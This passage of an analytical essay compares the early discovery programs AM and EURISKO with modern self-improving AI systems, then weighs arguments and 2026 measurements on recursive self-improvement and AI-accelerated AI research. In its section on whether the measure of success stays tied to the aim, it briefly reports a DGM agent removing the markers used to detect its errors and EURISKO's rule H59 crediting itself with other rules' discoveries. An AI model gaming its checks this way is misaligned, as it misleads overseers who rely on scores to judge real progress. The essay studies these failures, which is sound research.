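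*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the most direct descendant of EURISKO's meta-heuristics. A hyperagent contains one part that does a task and another that rewrites the whole program, including itself. The researchers ran each version five times and reported the median. On Polyglot, hyperagents improved about as much as DGM agents, although the hyperagents' improvement procedure wasn't designed for coding.

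They also worked on two very different tasks. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behavior while it learns to move. The table shows scores on tasks that the search had not used.

| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
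| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Improvement procedure fixed | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| DGM that people adapted to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The first column overstates the progress. The starting agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning that format. The difference between hyperagents and the adapted DGM was also not statistically significant. The results are good evidence that an editable procedure can replace work that people did by hand for each task, but not that it does the work better.

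A further experiment tested whether the improvement procedure had become better. The researchers took hyperagents from the paper and robot tasks and had them create agents for grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. The original procedure made almost no progress in 50 steps, and procedures from the adapted DGM made little, while those from hyperagents made substantial progress. The hyperagents had learned, among other things, to keep a lasting memory and to track which changes had worked, which also helped in the new field.

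Lenat had made a similar claim about EURISKO's general heuristics and the tournament rules of 1982, but Zhang and colleagues also had comparison runs without the learned procedure. They kept the scoring method fixed, and in the main experiments they also kept the method of choosing parents fixed. They state that their results do not establish unlimited or accelerating improvement.

### Solving problems and choosing them

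AM could not prove any of its conjectures. AI systems can now prove difficult theorems, and in autumn 2026 they settled several famous problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. But people had posed those problems and already knew that the answers would matter, whereas AM had to choose its own concepts and questions.

AlphaEvolve also depends on people to supply its problems. Most of the open problems on which it made discoveries came from the mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, who also advised on how to present them to the system. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later and larger study with AlphaEvolve, says that the user typically provides the scoring function. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts used the system, reports that they spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead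 it to valid solutions. They often learned what they should have asked for only after seeing early results.

Nobody appears to have published a version of EURISKO that replaces its variation operators with a language model. The modern system closest to AM is FERMAT, which Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues describe in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025). They note that most AI research in mathematics addresses predefined problems, and they built FERMAT to also study the invention of definitions and conjectures.

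FERMAT extends the approach of HR. It has nine hand-written rules for making definitions and four for making conjectures. It sends the conjectures to an automatic theorem prover. One rule, for example, turns the relation "x times z equals y" into "there is some z for which x times z equals y", which means that x divides y. The rules produce the concepts, and the language model writes and revises short programs that rate how interesting each concept is. FERMAT uses these ratings to decide what to develop next. A rating program scores well if it leads FERMAT to many of the concepts on a list of known ones.

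AlphaEvolve has a learned variation operator and a fixed score. FERMAT does nearly the reverse, keeping the older kind of operator and learning the score. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that the evolved scores led to notably more discoveries in elementary number theory and finite fields than hand-written ones.

That result suggests that interestingness rules can matter in this kind of search. Dietterich proposed that AM owed its success to its operators rather than its interestingness rules. If FERMAT's operators were just as productive, better rules should have made little difference. But FERMAT's operators are not the same as AM's, so the result does not refute Dietterich's explanation of AM.

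The FERMAT result is weaker evidence that a machine can choose new questions well. FERMAT is rewarded for finding concepts on a list of those mathematicians already value, and the language model was trained on a great deal of mathematics. An important concept missing from the list would receive no credit. Tsoukalas and colleagues made interestingness measurable by testing rediscovery, which avoids the hardest part of the problem Lenat set for AM.

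### Limits of the comparison

The modern experiments cannot establish that EURISKO had the right loop and only lacked a good variation operator, because other conditions changed along with the operator. Computers became vastly faster, and researchers chose problems with automatic scores that the evolving programs could not simply rewrite. With its original operators, EURISKO might have done much better on a modern computer with a reliable score, or it might have produced useless rules faster.

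How much a language model knew at the start is also much harder to determine than it was for AM. Readers can look through what Lenat supplied to AM, but outsiders usually cannot search a language model's training data. In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, Mossel (2026) argues that it is therefore often impossible to tell whether a model has reasoned its way to a result or repeated someone else's work. Researchers also seldom publish all their prompts and failed attempts, so readers cannot judge how much people contributed.

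The objection is strongest for results that resemble something already in print. It is weaker for a construction that beats every published record, since the model could hardly have copied all of it, though it may have copied the main idea. Mossel recommends that researchers release the training data, the model and the complete record of prompts. A few models already have public training data, so some experiments of this kind are possible now.

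*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) discusses AM and EURISKO as forerunners of current systems. It argues that because AM's notation matched mathematics, observers could easily be impressed by the results and credit the wrong part of the system. The paper therefore calls for tests that remove parts of a system and measure the effect.

If the recovered Traveller files are complete, researchers could run such a test on EURISKO. They could give the old operators and a language model the same number of simulated battles. They would run the comparison twice, once using EURISKO's own worth ratings to decide what to keep and once using only the battle results. They would also have to change the rules of the game, because the language model's training data probably includes descriptions of the winning fleet of 1981.

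## What the record implies for open-ended self-improvement

Testing EURISKO's operators against a language model would show which designs better fleets, but not whether either could keep improving indefinitely. Much of the current interest in EURISKO comes from that possibility. A wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum with much writing about AI, lists EURISKO among the first recursively self-improving systems, meaning systems whose improvements help them make further improvements.

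### Open-ended, repeated and accelerating improvement

An open-ended system can go on producing new and useful results without a fixed end point. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, make this idea exact. They consider a system that produces a series of artifacts, such as aircraft designs or programs, and an observer who studies them in order and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if its artifacts are both novel and learnable:

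```
Novel:      for all t and all T > t, there is a T' > T with E[ℓ(t, T')] > E[ℓ(t, T)]
Learnable:  for all t < t' < T,  E[ℓ(t', T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]
```

A series of artifacts is novel if, no matter when the observer stops learning, every artifact is eventually followed by a less predictable one. It is learnable if seeing more of the series makes later artifacts easier to predict. Random static on a television is not novel for long, because the observer soon learns all there is to know about it. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels is not learnable, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next. The nested lists in EURISKO's log of March 1981 are not novel, because anyone who sees how each list contains the previous one can predict the rest.

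The result depends on the observer. A student of engineering may find a series of aircraft designs new and instructive, while a mouse could learn nothing from them and a far more advanced engineer would find nothing new. The error measure ℓ also determines which features of an artifact count. The definition therefore leaves the observer to decide what is interesting, a problem Lenat tried to solve with AM's rules.

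Hughes and colleagues also distinguish systems that stay open-ended forever from those that do so for a limited time. Their example of the second kind is AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training, because the tasks were not varied enough and its neural network was too small. A finite run can only show how long a system has stayed open-ended so far, not that it will stay so forever.

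A system can be open-ended without changing how it learns. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended within Go, although it never changed its learning method. Self-improvement may stop after one step or continue at a steady or slowing pace, as when the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) raised its test score over 80 steps. Improvement accelerates only if equal gains take less and less time or effort, and self-improvement causes this acceleration only if earlier gains, rather than extra money or staff, explain it.

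### The argument for continuing growth

The best-known argument for accelerating improvement comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design even better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

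The conclusion needs more than a series of better machines. If each machine improves on the last by half as much as the one before, the improvements never stop, but together they add up to only twice the first one. Continuing growth depends on at least five premises:

1. The system can improve whatever makes its improvements.
2. Each gain makes enough further gains possible.
3. The system's way of representing ideas keeps up with the ideas.
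4. Its measure of success stays tied to the real aim.
5. Outside knowledge and experiments do not become the limit.

### Can a system improve its own improver?

EURISKO partly met this condition. It wrote heuristics that could guide the writing of other heuristics, but all its changes to its control loop caused bugs. This may reflect an engineering fault rather than a limit on self-improvement, because Lenat let the program edit its only working copy. The DGM supports this explanation, since its agents edited copies and improved agents made better changes than the starting agent did.

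However, the language model inside those agents stayed the same, so the DGM could improve only the software around it. An AI company can go further by using one model to help build the next. AlphaEvolve did this on a small scale when it cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. Halving the training time would take 69 successive cuts of that size. The first premise is therefore true of some existing systems, but it does not specify how large the gains are.

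### How many gains does each gain allow?

A simple model shows why the size matters. Suppose a program starts with N rules, and each rule leads to an average of r new ones that are just as productive as the old. The first rules produce Nr new ones, those produce Nr², and so on. If r is below 1, the total approaches a limit:

```
N + Nr + Nr² + Nr³ + ... = N / (1 − r)
```

If r is 1, every generation adds N rules and the total grows steadily forever. If r is above 1, each generation is larger than the last. With an r of 1.1, for example, the tenth generation after the original set is about 2.6 times its size. If each generation takes the same amount of time, growth accelerates.

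Lenat gave EURISKO 50 heuristics to replace AM's larger set, and he counted 11 valuable new ones after its 500-hour run in mathematics, or 0.22 for each starting heuristic. If each generation produced new heuristics at that rate, successive generations would contain 50, 11, 2.4 and 0.5 heuristics, and the total would approach 50 / 0.78, or about 64. EURISKO would then have already found 11 of the roughly 14 new heuristics it was ever going to find.

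This calculation is only an illustration, because nobody measured r. The 500-hour run may not have begun with exactly these 50 heuristics. Lenat also did not record which rules produced the 11, so some of them may have come from other new rules. The original 50 might also have produced more in a longer run. The model assumes that new rules are as productive as old ones, but many of EURISKO's rules only excluded bad changes. It also leaves out the seven new kinds of slot and Lenat's help.

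The value of r need not stay constant either. It may fall as a program uses up the easy ideas, or rise as it acquires more ideas to combine. When r is near 1, a small change in it greatly changes the total number of rules. Starting from 50 rules, an r of 0.9 gives a total of 500, an r of 0.99 gives 5,000, and an r of 1 gives no limit. A program could therefore behave much like EURISKO for a long time and then very differently after a modest improvement.

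Turing had used a similar analogy in 1950, when he compared a mind to an atomic pile. A neutron entering the pile causes a disturbance that dies away if the pile is below a critical size and grows if it is above that size. Turing suggested that the effect of a new idea dies away in most human minds, and asked whether it could grow in a machine.

### Yudkowsky, Hanson and Lenat on EURISKO

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson discussed EURISKO in a series of blog posts in late 2008. Yudkowsky thought it had stalled because its improvements did not lead to enough further improvements. Its changes were either blind or made by simple rules, and it lacked the kind of insight that lets people skip most of a search space. On this reading, EURISKO's failure is weak evidence about how a machine that starts with human-level understanding and can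 edit itself would perform. Yudkowsky expected a system that uses its gains to improve itself further either to stall or to improve explosively, since steady growth would require the returns on each improvement to fall within a very narrow range.

In *I Heart Cyc*, Hanson defended the lesson Lenat had drawn, arguing that programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little, and that their design matters less than researchers tend to think. He also expected progress to come from many small innovations that spread between groups, so he thought a single project was unlikely to get far ahead of the rest of the world.

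In terms of the model, Yudkowsky, Lenat and Hanson all thought EURISKO's r was too low, but they disagreed about how to raise it. Yudkowsky would have looked for better insight, while the other two would have added knowledge. Language models are some evidence for each side, since they needed enormous amounts of human knowledge but acquired it through a general learning method. "Insight" is hard to test as an explanation because nobody can measure it except by success.

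Researchers have begun to measure how much improvement an AI system can produce for a given cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. Volunteers had already cut the training time of a small language model from about 45 minutes to under two, through 82 documented improvements. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement had taken people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. Six AI models tried to reduce the time further, starting from a late, highly optimized version, and each could spend up to $10,000. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved improvements of about 1% and 1.5%.

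By that measure, people were still cheaper for all but small gains, though stronger models have since appeared. The agents also worked on a training program that was not their own, so their gains did not make them better at finding further gains. To estimate r, the researchers would have to feed each improvement back into the system and compare the cost of the next round with that of the last.

### Does the representation keep up?

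Lenat thought AM declined partly because its definitions grew too long for its operators to edit. Haase described the same problem quantitatively. If a program combines only the concepts it starts with, the number of new definitions it can form is polynomial in the number of those concepts, so it soon runs out of new ones. A program that meets Haase's closure condition can also combine its own results, so the number of possible concepts grows exponentially with the number of cycles.

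Language models have certainly reduced Lenat's difficulty a great deal, because they can make sensible changes to much longer programs, but they may not have removed it. When Gideoni and colleagues restated one mathematical problem themselves, the record improved far more than it had through AlphaEvolve's search. This suggests that finding a better representation can help more than a long search within the old one. A self-improving system would have to find better representations repeatedly. Hyperagents can attempt this, because they can rewrite all of their own code, but the published experiments do not isolate how well they do it.

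### Does the measure of success stay tied to the aim?

EURISKO's H59 credited itself with other rules' discoveries, and a DGM agent removed the markers used to detect its errors. Such failures are particularly serious in a system that improves itself, because a program that selects its successors by a faulty score may get better at exploiting the fault with each generation, and the score will show this as progress.

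The natural reply is to put the score out of the program's reach, which works very well in some fields. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, however much an invalid one would raise the program's score, and AI systems have made great progress in mathematics with such checks. But a proof checker cannot test whether a theorem is worth proving. "A better AI system" is a much vaguer aim than a valid proof, so developers use collections of tests as a substitute. Even a protected test can mislead them if the system gets better at the test but not at the work the test is meant to represent. The premise is therefore easiest to satisfy for narrow aims, while Good's argument concerns a machine that is better at everything.

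### Do knowledge and experiments become the limit?

Lenat warned that a program experimenting inside a simulator could discover only what the simulator contained. Hughes and colleagues make a related point about language models that learn from a fixed collection of text. They argue that to keep making discoveries, a system must test its ideas against some source of evidence and decide what to learn from next.

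AlphaGo Zero shows that outside data can be unnecessary, but Go has exact rules and can be simulated quickly. AI research falls between Go and laboratory science. A program can run the experiments itself, but the large ones take weeks and need expensive computers.

Even when AI speeds up most of the work, the remaining part can hold everything else back. If it makes a share p of the work s times as fast, the speed of the whole is:

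```
overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)
```

If AI does nine-tenths of a job ten times as fast, the whole job goes about 5.3 times as fast. However fast the AI gets, the whole job can never go more than ten times as fast while people do the last tenth at their old speed. This limit follows from Amdahl's law. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic encountered it when its model Claude began to write so much code that human review became the constraint.

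Researchers disagree about how severe the effect is in AI development. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Anthropic's own estimate implied around forty times as fast. The severity also changes as AI takes over more of the slow steps, so a limit need not be permanent.

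### Measures of AI research by AI in late 2026

Leading AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones. In autumn 2026, several of them published figures on the results, but the figures measure different things.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much work AI does in the company's AI research and development. The index is based on a scale from AL0, for no AI involvement, to AL5, for full autonomy. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development had reached AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that none had reached AL5.

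The index shows a rapid change in who does the work, but it doesn't measure how fast the work gets done. A company could hand a quarter of its tasks to AI and still wait just as long for its main experiments. Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledged the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work.

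Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant acceleration in AI progress, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The company surveyed 12 senior leaders and specialists and tracked an index of 92 tests. The index rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. This 30% increase was not statistically significant, so the data are compatible with either no acceleration or a moderate one. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human work.

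The same article reports that Google co-founder Sergey Brin spoke that week of the company starting on recursive self-improvement, because Gemini models were already helping to create the next version. Both statements can be true, since a model can help build its successor without making the work measurably faster. Brin also expected Google to be a couple of models ahead by the time the video of the discussion came out, so his remarks may partly concern newer systems. His remarks are weaker evidence than the report because they include no measurement.

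The best evidence of a speedup comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured by an index of test scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the current speedup came from Anthropic's use of its own AI.

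METR had unusual access, but readers cannot check much of its reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. The tests are also mostly well-defined tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI handles in real work are much shorter than forecasts based on such tests suggest.

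In an assessment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next 12 months. This bears directly on whether experiments will become the limit, but METR was not confident in its conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

A second METR analysis concerns a more basic measure, pretraining loss. Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* gave this loss for OpenAI's models on OpenAI's own code. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for a model that began to solve major open problems in mathematics. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave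 to the correct next piece of text rose from about 37% to 47%.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the figures OpenAI published for 13 models, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The rate of improvement clearly changed, but the loss alone does not explain why. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term investment in research and computing, and less to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) similarly suggests that two years of human research produced results at once, just as OpenAI had spare computing power to use on it. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the philosopher Toby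 Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artifact of measurement.

Pretraining loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models on Anthropic's index of test scores:

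| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but very different abilities, and GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but not the highest score. A sevenfold change in how fast loss falls therefore need not mean a sevenfold change in how fast models become more capable.

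Both METR analyses describe a shift from one steady rate to a faster one. If r is above 1, self-improvement should make the line keep getting steeper, because each gain should shorten the wait for the next. A single change of slope could be the start of such a curve or a one-time benefit from better tools, and telling them apart will take several more generations of models. In January 2026, before any of these figures appeared, *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research center CSET, warned that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

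A more direct test would copy the DGM experiment in which the starting agent made every change. A company would have one team develop a model using its newest AI and another team develop one using last year's, with equal staff, time and computing power. No company appears to have published such a comparison. It would be very expensive at full scale but could begin with small models.
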